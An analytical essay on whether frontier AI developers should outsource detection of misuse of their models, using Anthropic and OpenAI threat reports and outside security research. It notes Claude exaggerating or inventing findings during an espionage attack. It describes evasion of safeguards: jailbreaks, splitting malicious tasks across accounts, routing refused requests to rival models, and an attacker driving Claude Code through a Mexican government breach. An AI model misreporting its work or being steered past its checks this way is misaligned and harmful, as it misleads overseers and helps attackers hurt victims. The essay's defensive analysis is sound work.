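# Should frontier AI developers outsource the detection of misuse of their own models?

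## What misuse detection involves and which parts can be bought

Misuse detection means finding and stopping people who use an AI model for purposes that its developer forbids because they harm others. These purposes include hacking, fraud, surveillance, weapons work and covert influence campaigns. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models and serve them to businesses and the public. A developer's trust and safety team writes the usage rules, reviews suspected violations and acts against accounts. Some developers also employ investigators who specialise in threat intelligence, which is evidence about malicious actors' identities, methods and infrastructure.

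A developer can also pay suppliers, outside firms that provide intelligence, testing, tools or review work, and it can leave some of the checking to its own customers. It can therefore decide separately whether to outsource each part of the work. The parts differ most in whether they require usage logs, which are the stored prompts, responses and account data that let someone reconstruct what a user did. Logs contain private conversations and customers' trade secrets, which are some of the most sensitive data a developer holds, so a supplier raises few privacy problems if it can do its job without them.

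### The work in six steps

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Other developers may divide the work differently, but these steps are a convenient way to describe it.

Detection can begin on or off the developer's platform. Anthropic, for example, draws on its detection tools, its enforcement team, "intelligence partners" and open sources. A partner's tip or a forum post advertising a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safeguards) can alert the developer without anyone reading usage logs. Detection on the platform relies heavily on classifiers, automated systems that score conversations or accounts for signs of misuse. When a score passes a threshold, the system can block the model's response or flag the conversation or account for review.

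In a June 2025 report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, described several ways to build a misuse detector. The simplest is to instruct an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful. This takes little effort to set up, but each text checked adds computing cost and delay, and a user can evade detection by splitting a malicious task into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. A developer can instead train a dedicated classifier model, which takes longer to build but costs less to run. It can also use a probe, a small classifier that works from the model's internal calculations. A probe adds almost no delay but generally needs retraining for each new model version. A supplier can sell a text classifier to any developer, but to build a probe it would need access to the internal calculations of the model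 being monitored.

Classifiers can score a conversation as it happens, without a stored record, but some misuse is visible only across many interactions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. In the paper's method, developed at Anthropic, a language model first compresses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (word fragments). It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report with a harm rating and pointers to representative interactions. A human reviewer reads the report, checks the cited interactions and looks at a random sample of others. When staff compared individual summaries with the originals, they judged 96%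 accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which its instructions had not specifically covered.

Anthropic applies the same access rules to such summaries as to the original text, so it does not treat them as harmless to show a supplier.

Stored traffic is more useful for detecting some kinds of misuse than others. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes a plan to run classifiers over past traffic to find jailbreaks in use. Anthropic reasoned that these classifiers could outperform real-time ones because they don't have to be fast. By its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had given this measure less emphasis because it had found that the measure did not lead to enough action to be a priority.

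Investigation depends on logs more than any other step does. Investigators have to establish what the user was doing and how, and the prompts and responses are usually the only full record of that. Attribution, the attempt to identify who is behind the activity, combines the logs with evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, notes that the company's attribution of one espionage operation was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. A supplier with years of records on hacking groups could help a good deal with attribution without reading any conversations. The developer would need to give it only indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a domain name or file hash, that let others recognise the same attacker.

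Disruption means banning the accounts. This requires little new information, but it requires administrative control over the platform. A supplier can recommend bans, but letting it impose them would give it power over the developer's customers.

To strengthen its safeguards, a developer needs examples of attacks that worked or nearly worked. It can find some in its logs. Anthropic updated its classifiers after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders can also supply examples. In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, researchers took about 16,000 prompts from an exercise in which invited participants attacked the safeguards, and divided them by date. They had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, then trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.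 Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and required no conversations from ordinary users.

The last step is sharing findings with governments, other companies and the public. The developer needs its logs to produce the findings, but the recipients may need only the indicators and a description of the method.

### Why human review is expensive

Someone has to decide whether a flag is correct. People handle ambiguous cases better than automated systems, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but human review is slow and hard to scale, and reviewers may have to read private material.

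Suppose that a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to malicious users. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. That sounds excellent. The classifier produces 950 true flags. It also produces about 10,000 false positives, flags on legitimate use, because 0.1% of 9,999,000 accounts is 9,999. The share of flags that are right is therefore

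950 ÷ (950 + 9,999) ≈ 8.7%,

or roughly one in eleven.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag (again an invented figure), the 10,949 flags take about 1,800 hours, close to a year of full-time work for one person. Repeating this every month would require about a dozen reviewers for this classifier alone. A higher catch rate would hardly help, because even if the classifier caught all 1,000 malicious accounts, only 9% of its flags would be right. The workload depends mostly on the false positive rate. At 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the false flags would drop to about 1,000 and nearly half of all flags would be right. But a stricter threshold usually lets more misuse through, a trade-off the Forum regards as inherent in detection.

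A developer with too many flags can also add a second automated check instead of hiring more reviewers, inside or outside the company. If the check kept 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, reviewers would have about 1,855 flags to examine, 46% of them correct, and the developer would miss another 95 malicious accounts. Summaries like those Sumers and colleagues built can do some of this sorting.

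Even a false positive rate of 0.1% may be optimistic where legitimate users work close to a forbidden subject. In the retraining experiment, Anthropic's false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A reviewer without specialist training would struggle to tell which of those questions were dangerous.

Outsourcing is attractive because most of the labour goes into clearing innocent people, the volume can rise suddenly, and content moderation firms already employ large numbers of reviewers. The main objection is that most of the accounts a supplier's staff would open belong to people who have done nothing wrong, about ten of every eleven in the invented example.

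### Five ways to use outsiders

**Buying intelligence gathered outside the platform** does not require giving the supplier access to logs. The supplier watches forums, criminal markets and other places where malicious actors talk or trade. Anthropic pays threat intelligence vendors to monitor the deep and dark web, the parts of the internet that ordinary search engines do not reach. The vendors look for jailbreaks relevant to chemical and biological weapons, black markets in jailbreaks, and leaked API keys, the credentials that software uses to access the model. Keys from organisations exempt from some safeguards are a particular concern. A vendor can report that a jailbreak is on sale, but Anthropic has to check its own traffic to learn whether anyone has used it on Claude.

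**Licensing classifiers or tools** gives a developer a supplier's technology and can leave the decisions with the developer. OpenAI (2025) uses the Safer classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, along with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Buying makes sense here because known abuse material is much the same problem on every platform, and a shared list saves each company from compiling its own. A developer can avoid exposing its logs by running a licensed classifier on its own machines, but a hosted service receives the content it checks.

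**Hiring outside reviewers** lets a supplier's employees see flagged conversations. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), a register of the outside companies that handle its business customers' data. As of June 2, 2026, it lists TaskUs (in the Philippines) and Accenture (in the United States, Canada and the Philippines) as moderators of content from the API and ChatGPT Business, and Cinder Technologies as the provider of the moderation platform. OpenAI may share samples of content that its own models have flagged, and the platform keeps them only during the review. The suppliers process the samples "to assist OpenAI in its review", so OpenAI makes the final judgement, at least formally. The register does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

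**Leaving review to the customer** means that the organisation whose employees use the model checks for misuse. OpenAI does this for private GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that a person or workspace keeps to itself. Moderation starts only when the customer initiates it, for instance because a colleague has reported one. The customer's role is greatest under zero data retention, a contract term that requires the developer to discard prompts and responses after processing them, so any lasting log is the customer's. The customer knows what its staff are supposed to be doing, but it can't see how other customers use the model and is poorly placed to catch misuse that its own management has ordered.

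**Paying per finding** means running a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid weakness they report. Anthropic runs one through HackerOne and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in a dangerous subject. Participants attack the safeguards from accounts set up for the purpose, so they don't need access to anyone else's logs. Their reports show the developer which weaknesses a malicious user could exploit, but the developer still has to detect actual misuse.

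All five differ from pre-release testing, which developers also buy. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, classes monitoring as an intervention at deployment and puts pre-deployment evaluations in a separate category. For instance, the consulting firm Deloitte graded plans for acquiring biological weapons that participants in an Anthropic trial had drafted with Claude's help. That work measures what a model could do for a malicious user but doesn't identify malicious users. Bounties are a borderline case, because Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significantly changed classifier. They belong with detection to the extent that they reveal how people could get past the safeguards of a model already in use.

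### How much developers hand over

The documents above show Anthropic paying for outside intelligence and bounties, and OpenAI paying for tools and reviewers. Neither company describes outsourcing all of its misuse detection. Anthropic's own staff investigate and issue bans, and OpenAI says its moderation suppliers assist its own review.

This evidence does not establish a settled division of labour. Anthropic's list of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse includes no hired reviewers, but the company has redacted one entry and the list is not an inventory of suppliers, so Anthropic may also use them. OpenAI's register lists companies and their purposes, but does not include how many flags each company handles or how often OpenAI overrules its decisions.

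Evidence from two companies is also weak support for claims about the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found commitments to safeguards at deployment in all twelve of the published policies it compared. That count does not show who operates the safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. A developer could have outsourced everything from the first flag to the final ban without outsiders knowing.

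## What the in-house teams at Anthropic and OpenAI have found

Anthropic and OpenAI both employ investigators who can read usage logs, and both publish reports on operations they have shut down. These reports are the best public evidence of what a developer can learn from its own records. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and weapons development.

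### A Russian espionage operation

Anthropic gives each malicious actor it tracks a number beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". GTG-20006 is the espionage operation it linked to Midnight Blizzard. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the operators targeted, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, along with companies in the drone industry. The operators copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

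Much of this left traces outside Anthropic. A manufacturer can discover that someone has copied its mailboxes. The operators also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to attack guests' devices. Microsoft had publicly described the method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. A security firm working for one of the victims could probably have reconstructed a good part of the intrusion there.

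It would have had much more trouble learning how the operators worked. They had set up AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until nothing detected it. A victim would have seen only the versions that reached its own machines. The people running the operation stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions, which could also be established only from the logs.

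The logs also covered what happened before and after the intrusions. Investigators could see the names of organisations that appeared only in the group's plans, which had not yet been attacked and so had no evidence to find. After stealing the vision system's software, the operators spent several days working out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. Even if the company had noticed the theft, it would not have known how much the operators had learned from the files.

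### A distillation campaign

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distill their own models because it is a cheap way to make a small model more capable. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission. The largest case it has measured is GTG-16005, which it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million a day.

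Many of these exchanges were software engineering tasks, and a reviewer who read one could easily have mistaken it for a programmer's normal work. But the operators had added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and they converted that reasoning into training examples. An investigator has to compare requests across thousands of accounts and combine them with the accounts' sign-up, payment and connection data to recognise this as one campaign. Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

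Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attribution, but it has not published the evidence that ties the accounts to Alibaba. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) notes that, in the same week, three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation. This makes the general accusation more credible but does not confirm the count. It also adds less support if the agencies relied on the developers' own evidence.

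Two related cases show how sensitive the logs can be. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as its own model's, so Anthropic received the customers' material. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance footage of one person, and another had submitted working login details from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek had forwarded requests in the same way, including some that exposed access to a Russian government database. None of these customers had knowingly dealt with Anthropic. If Anthropic had hired a supplier to review flags on these accounts, the supplier's staff would have seen this material too.

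### Cases that began with a tip

Investigators with full access to the logs still need to know where to look. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some indication of how the company found each of the nine influence operations it covers. Two of those investigations began with an outside tip.

One tip came from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which had investigated a radio station in the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The outside researchers also confirmed the identities of people in the network. Anthropic could then add that a Russian-speaking manager inside the operation had used Claude to write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to score employees' articles, and to recommend whom to dismiss. The manager also asked Claude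 to name real people as militants, hoping to provoke the security forces into acting against them, but Claude refused.

The other tip came from OpenAI and led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate a Russian-run campaign in Africa nicknamed "No Bell".

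Anthropic attributes the other seven influence cases to its own detections and investigations. It does not say what first drew its attention to the hacking cases, including GTG-20006. Nine influence cases are too few and too selective a sample to estimate how often tips matter, but the two that began with tips show that people without access to the logs can prompt an investigation that the in-house team had not started. Anthropic does not describe the source of either tip as a paid supplier.

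### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies cannot show which kinds of misuse are common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic used to update its classifiers, comes closer by studying 832 banned accounts. These were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber-related violations in the year to March 2026, chosen because the researchers knew enough about each account's activity to classify it.

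For each account, they summarized what the user had done and extracted the hacking techniques. They matched these techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks, which gave them 13,873 observations. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the actor appeared, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm had resulted or could result.

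Security analysts often multiply such components instead of adding them. Guru and colleagues decided against this because a single zero would make the whole score zero. Someone who had used Claude to build working malware but had no known victim would then count as no risk, even though a developer wants to catch such a person early. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how concerned the developer should be but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

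| What the users did with Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developed attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguised files or code | 64.7% |
| Collected data from compromised computers | 55.9% |
| Weakened a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moved from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks, and far fewer used Claude to move around inside a network they had already entered. About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The 54 users who moved through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this gap may come from how the score is built, because someone already inside a victim's network will tend to score higher on harm.

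Technical skill and the number of techniques an actor used correlated only weakly with risk (0.28 and 0.27), although analysts have traditionally treated both as signs of danger. The Chinese group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had connected those techniques so that Claude could carry out long stretches of an attack by itself. A threat intelligence supplier can often identify techniques from traces on a victim's computers, but it would find it harder to see how an attacker had organised the model's work, which is mostly recorded in the developer's logs.

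The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The paper interprets this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledges that better detection may have contributed.

The number of riskier accounts for every 100 low-risk ones rose from about 50 in the first half to about 128 in the second. Better detection alone could explain this rise if Anthropic had become roughly two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts and no better at catching the others. That would be a large improvement, but not an absurd one for a company that is developing new classifiers. The score also draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so a change to them could affect the results in a second way.

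Guru and colleagues also cite a change in the requests themselves, with more users looking up accounts on a target's systems and fewer developing malware. But this could also reflect which users Anthropic was catching. Nobody outside the company can tell the two explanations apart without knowing what share of malicious users it caught in each half of the year.

### One official's ChatGPT account

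In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included posting negative comments on social media, complaining to politicians while posing as foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. OpenAI reports that its model refused to help.

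At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtags in the report and found matching posts on X, Pixiv (an art-sharing site) and Blogspot (a blogging service). Almost nobody had seen the posts, and the YouTube videos the investigators found had fewer than ten views each.

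The user had also asked for help with reports on a much larger programme of what they called "cyber special operations". These documents described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers. They also recorded that, of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments.

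An outside researcher could have found the posts about Takaichi, since they were public, but would have had little reason to look for cartoons that hardly anyone had viewed. The cartoons' connection to a Chinese police official was visible in the ChatGPT account but not on the page.

The claims in the documents may not all be true. Officials have reasons to exaggerate when they report to superiors, and a log records only what the user typed. Some claims matched outside evidence. For example, the user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not prove or disprove all the claims, in part because only the social media companies had the necessary evidence.

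The case also shows that it can be hard to decide when to ban a user. The refusal did not prevent the campaign, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user still had an account two weeks later. OpenAI does not say when it noticed the refused request or whether it left the account open deliberately. An immediate ban would have prevented OpenAI from getting the later evidence, but a delay gives a malicious user more time with the model. A reviewer who sees only one flagged conversation cannot weigh these against each other, because that requires knowledge of the wider investigation.

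### Misuse spread over several models

Even a developer's own team sees only the part of an operation that passes through its models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding actors who appeared to use several AI models. For example, the Russian operators of a network called "Stop News" had ChatGPT write detailed instructions for generating video clips, apparently to use with another company's model, though OpenAI could not confirm which one. OpenAI added in its February 2026 report that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform.

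Anthropic has since described an operation that divided its work between several models. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 personas. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The studio also paid real people to make video calls. A small model from another developer suggested replies for them, and an image model produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving people for money. Anthropic could see this only by looking at the whole operation, and even then it had logs for only one of the models.

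A refusal by one model may also send the user to another. Anthropic investigated a platform for life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform's developer used a zero data retention service to hide content and had built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic's records would either show such a request as a success for its safeguards or not show it at all.

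Some misuse runs on models that no developer monitors. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished platform ran on models installed locally. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design, but the platform kept working.

Developers sometimes learn from each other's publications that their misuse cases are connected. OpenAI recognised that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before and called "A2Z". Each company had logs only for its own part. A supplier with several developers as clients might find such connections sooner, if the clients let it compare their data.

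### What the reports leave out

All of this evidence comes from cases that the companies chose to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That selection is sensible for warning others about new threats, but it is a poor basis for assessing how well a team performs. Neither company's reports provide the figures needed for that assessment: how many flags the team received, how many were wrong, how long malicious users had access before a ban, and how much misuse the team missed.

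Missed operations are the hardest to count because the developer doesn't know about them. It could estimate their number by having testers imitate malicious users and recording how many its staff caught, but the reports don't include this figure. They also omit a second useful figure, the number of cases that someone else found first, such as an intrusion into Mexican government systems that an outside security firm discovered.

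Anthropic admits to some individual failures. In one surveillance case linked to Chinese security agencies, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into more innocent-looking tasks. These admissions are useful, but they only cover operations that Anthropic eventually caught, and the ones it never caught may have been better hidden.

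A few cases also give clues about how quickly misuse is detected. A hacker who targeted European political parties ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, and a criminal group used one stolen key for about three weeks. For the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a detection date of mid-September and describes ten days of investigation after that. It doesn't say when the attackers first used Claude, so the more important interval, from first use to detection, is unknown.

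The reports give even less information about mistaken bans. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity it examines falls into a "gray zone", where translating a text or building a website could be innocent or part of an attack. It decides by looking at patterns of behaviour, which is reasonable, but it does not report how often it is wrong.

Misuse is especially difficult to detect in biology. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It published five cases that worried it, but said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm. In two of the five, which concerned venoms and toxins, it banned the accounts for evading its rules on supported countries. Those bans may well have been correct under the rules, but they do not show whether the research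 was dangerous.

### The developer's interest in the result

A developer has reasons not to investigate its own users too closely. Investigators cost money, and some of the people they ban are paying customers. Publishing the results can also be embarrassing, because each case involves someone using the company's product to do harm. If a developer quietly did less of this work, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

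The strength of these pressures is hard to judge because neither company reports how much revenue it loses by banning users. They are probably weaker when the user has paid with stolen cards or is using a victim's API key. In distillation cases, the developer itself is harmed because a competitor is copying its product. Commercial interest alone would give Anthropic good reason to pursue Alibaba, so its effort there is weak evidence of how hard it works to protect strangers from dating scams.

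Publication can also serve as advertising, because a report about formidable attackers makes the model seem powerful and the company vigilant. The Associated Press noted in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), carried by WDBO, that Anthropic released its September 2026 report while it was planning to go public and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the date for either reason, but a company in that position benefits from being seen to catch misuse.

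This suspicion was central to the dispute over the November 2025 espionage report. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. According to Anthropic, the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack conducted mostly without human intervention.

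Several security specialists were unimpressed. Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". After a US senator expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour their own companies, were manipulating him.

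The more practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf", CyberScoop reported. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without indicators, other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them. Government agencies, by contrast, had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

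The best defence of such reports is *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester. Forrester argues that only the companies providing the models can see this kind of misuse, so the alternative to an imperfect report is often no report. It also thinks AI developers shouldn't be judged by the standards of leading security vendors, because they aren't leading security vendors. Forrester accepts that the reports are marketing, but thinks that defenders who dismiss them for that reason will miss useful information.

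Forrester is right that a self-interested report can still be accurate. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. An advertisement would have left this out. The attackers' reliance on common open-source tools, which Beaumont saw as a weakness of the story, may explain part of the missing evidence, since a file that thousands of security testers use does not identify an attacker.

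But this only partly answers the complaint about indicators. The group must have used some network addresses and accounts, and publishing those might have helped other victims recognise it. Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, but a private warning reaches only the victims the developer has found, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what the group did with Claude. Any organisation the group had attacked by other means would have needed public indicators.

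Anthropic's September 2026 report includes identifying details for some cases. For the dating apps, Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and app package names, and says it gave other details directly to Apple and Google. For several influence operations, it names fake news sites and social media accounts. It withholds the countries, institutions and biological agents in its biology cases because, it says, identifying the scientists could expose them to harm.

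A security team can now compare many of these lists with its own records, but the indicators do not help it test a claim such as the 80 to 90% figure. That figure depends on what the attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did in response, so someone from outside Anthropic would have to read the logs to check it.

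## The Mexican government intrusion, reported by an outside security firm

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that an attacker had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit had found the attacker's own copies of the conversations, which the attacker had left exposed on the internet. It had no access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's records. Unlike in the espionage cases that Anthropic disclosed, people outside the developer could read what the attacker had asked for and what the model had done.

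### The attack

According to Gambit Security (2026), the attack began in late December 2025 at Mexico's tax authority. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the other victims Gambit named, including the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. Gambit did not identify the attacker but doubted that a foreign government was involved.

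Claude Code did most of the technical work, writing attack tools and running commands on the agencies' networks. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen material, then gave the resulting reports back to Claude. Gambit followed its February announcement with a technical report on April 10. According to Live Science's summary of that report, *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity, and GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers. The attacker also built a system that forged official tax certificates.

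Gambit asked Dragos, a firm that specialises in securing industrial equipment, to examine the attack on the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but Claude recognised a server that connected the utility's office network to its industrial systems and rated it a valuable target. Claude then tried a long list of passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial equipment.

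Some of the figures changed between February and April:

| | February accounts | April technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a month | Late December to mid-February |
| Organisations | Nine, or ten government bodies and a financial institution | Nine government agencies |
| Prompts from the attacker | More than 1,000 | 1,088 |
| Commands the AI executed | "Thousands" | 5,317 |

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) contains the exact counts in the April column, which cover 34 sessions. These counts are better to use because Gambit had spent six more weeks on the files. Gambit's February press release was already inconsistent about the number of victims, giving nine institutions in its subheading but ten government bodies plus a financial institution in its text.

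Gambit says the attack exposed about 195 million identities. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so this is not a count of living victims. The total may include companies, dead people or duplicate records.

### Had the developers already noticed?

Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It acknowledged that the attacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, although Claude had still refused some requests after the campaign began. It added that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt this kind of misuse.

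OpenAI said that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. It also thanked Gambit for getting in touch. The claim that its tools refused is hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that GPT-4.1 analysed stolen data on a large scale. OpenAI may have been describing only the requests it had recognised as malicious. A request to summarise the contents of a server can look like ordinary office work if nothing in it reveals that the data is stolen.

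Neither statement gives the date the company first flagged the accounts. Anthropic's wording suggests that its investigation followed Gambit's message, but a classifier could have flagged the accounts earlier without anyone acting on the flag. OpenAI's wording is compatible with discovery before or after Gambit's message. The attacker kept working for about seven weeks. Dragos dates Gambit's recovery of the files to late February, when the campaign was already over. The attacker may have stopped because a developer had closed an account, but neither company has claimed this.

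The agencies' responses do not settle much either. The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems and said only federal networks were affected. The tax authority did not immediately comment, but SC Media later reported that it too had dismissed the account. Several other bodies did not immediately respond. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant this attack.

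An agency may have been breached without finding out, and a public body has reasons not to admit to losing tax records. But only the agencies could confirm from their own systems what the attacker took.

### Publicity and evidence

Gambit announced the research and $61 million in funding in the same press release. The company sells software that helps businesses recover from attacks and system failures, and it cited the Mexican case as a reason to spend more on recovery. It called the breach "one of the largest and most consequential government breaches ever recorded". A young security firm benefits from finding a dramatic case, especially if the damage is large and AI carried out most of the attack.

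At least one competitor, the security vendor CovertSwarm, thought this had affected the wording. It criticised "imprecise marketing language" that blurred the difference between Claude suggesting login details to try and Claude finding real ones. CovertSwarm thought it much more likely that Claude had made educated guesses or that the attacker already had the details.

The funding announcement is a good reason to distrust Gambit's descriptions of the attack and to check its totals, but it is weak evidence that the logs are fake. Anthropic could check Gambit's claims against its own records and would have benefited from disproving them, but it banned the accounts and conceded that the attacker had got past its safeguards. Dragos, which also sells security products, reached more restrained conclusions. It found that the attacker had relied on well-known techniques and that current models do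 not provide new capabilities against industrial systems.

Dragos worked from files that Gambit had recovered, so it could judge their contents but was less able to judge what was missing. The developers' bans confirm the misuse, but not that 150 gigabytes of data were stolen.

There is also no evidence that Gambit delayed a warning until its funding was ready. If Dragos has the date right, Gambit had the files for only a few days before it published, which may explain why some of the first figures were rough.

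### Logs that other attackers left behind

Gambit's discovery depended on a mistake that many attackers make, leaving their computers exposed to the internet. Coding tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini store records of prompts on the computers where they run, so a researcher who finds an exposed computer can read those records without asking the developer.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, is based on a large collection of such files. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the attackers had exposed them by accident (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*). Researchers can also get such files from a victim. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who used a hacked server as a base. The server's owner copied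 the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine and gave them to the researchers.

The people in the Talos study ranged from beginners to skilled operators. One person, who seemed to know little about programming, already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted software to flood websites with traffic from them. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had built the basic tools. A French-speaking operator had a list of 9,180 internet hosts to attack, and the files collected on the operator's server came from 54 targets.

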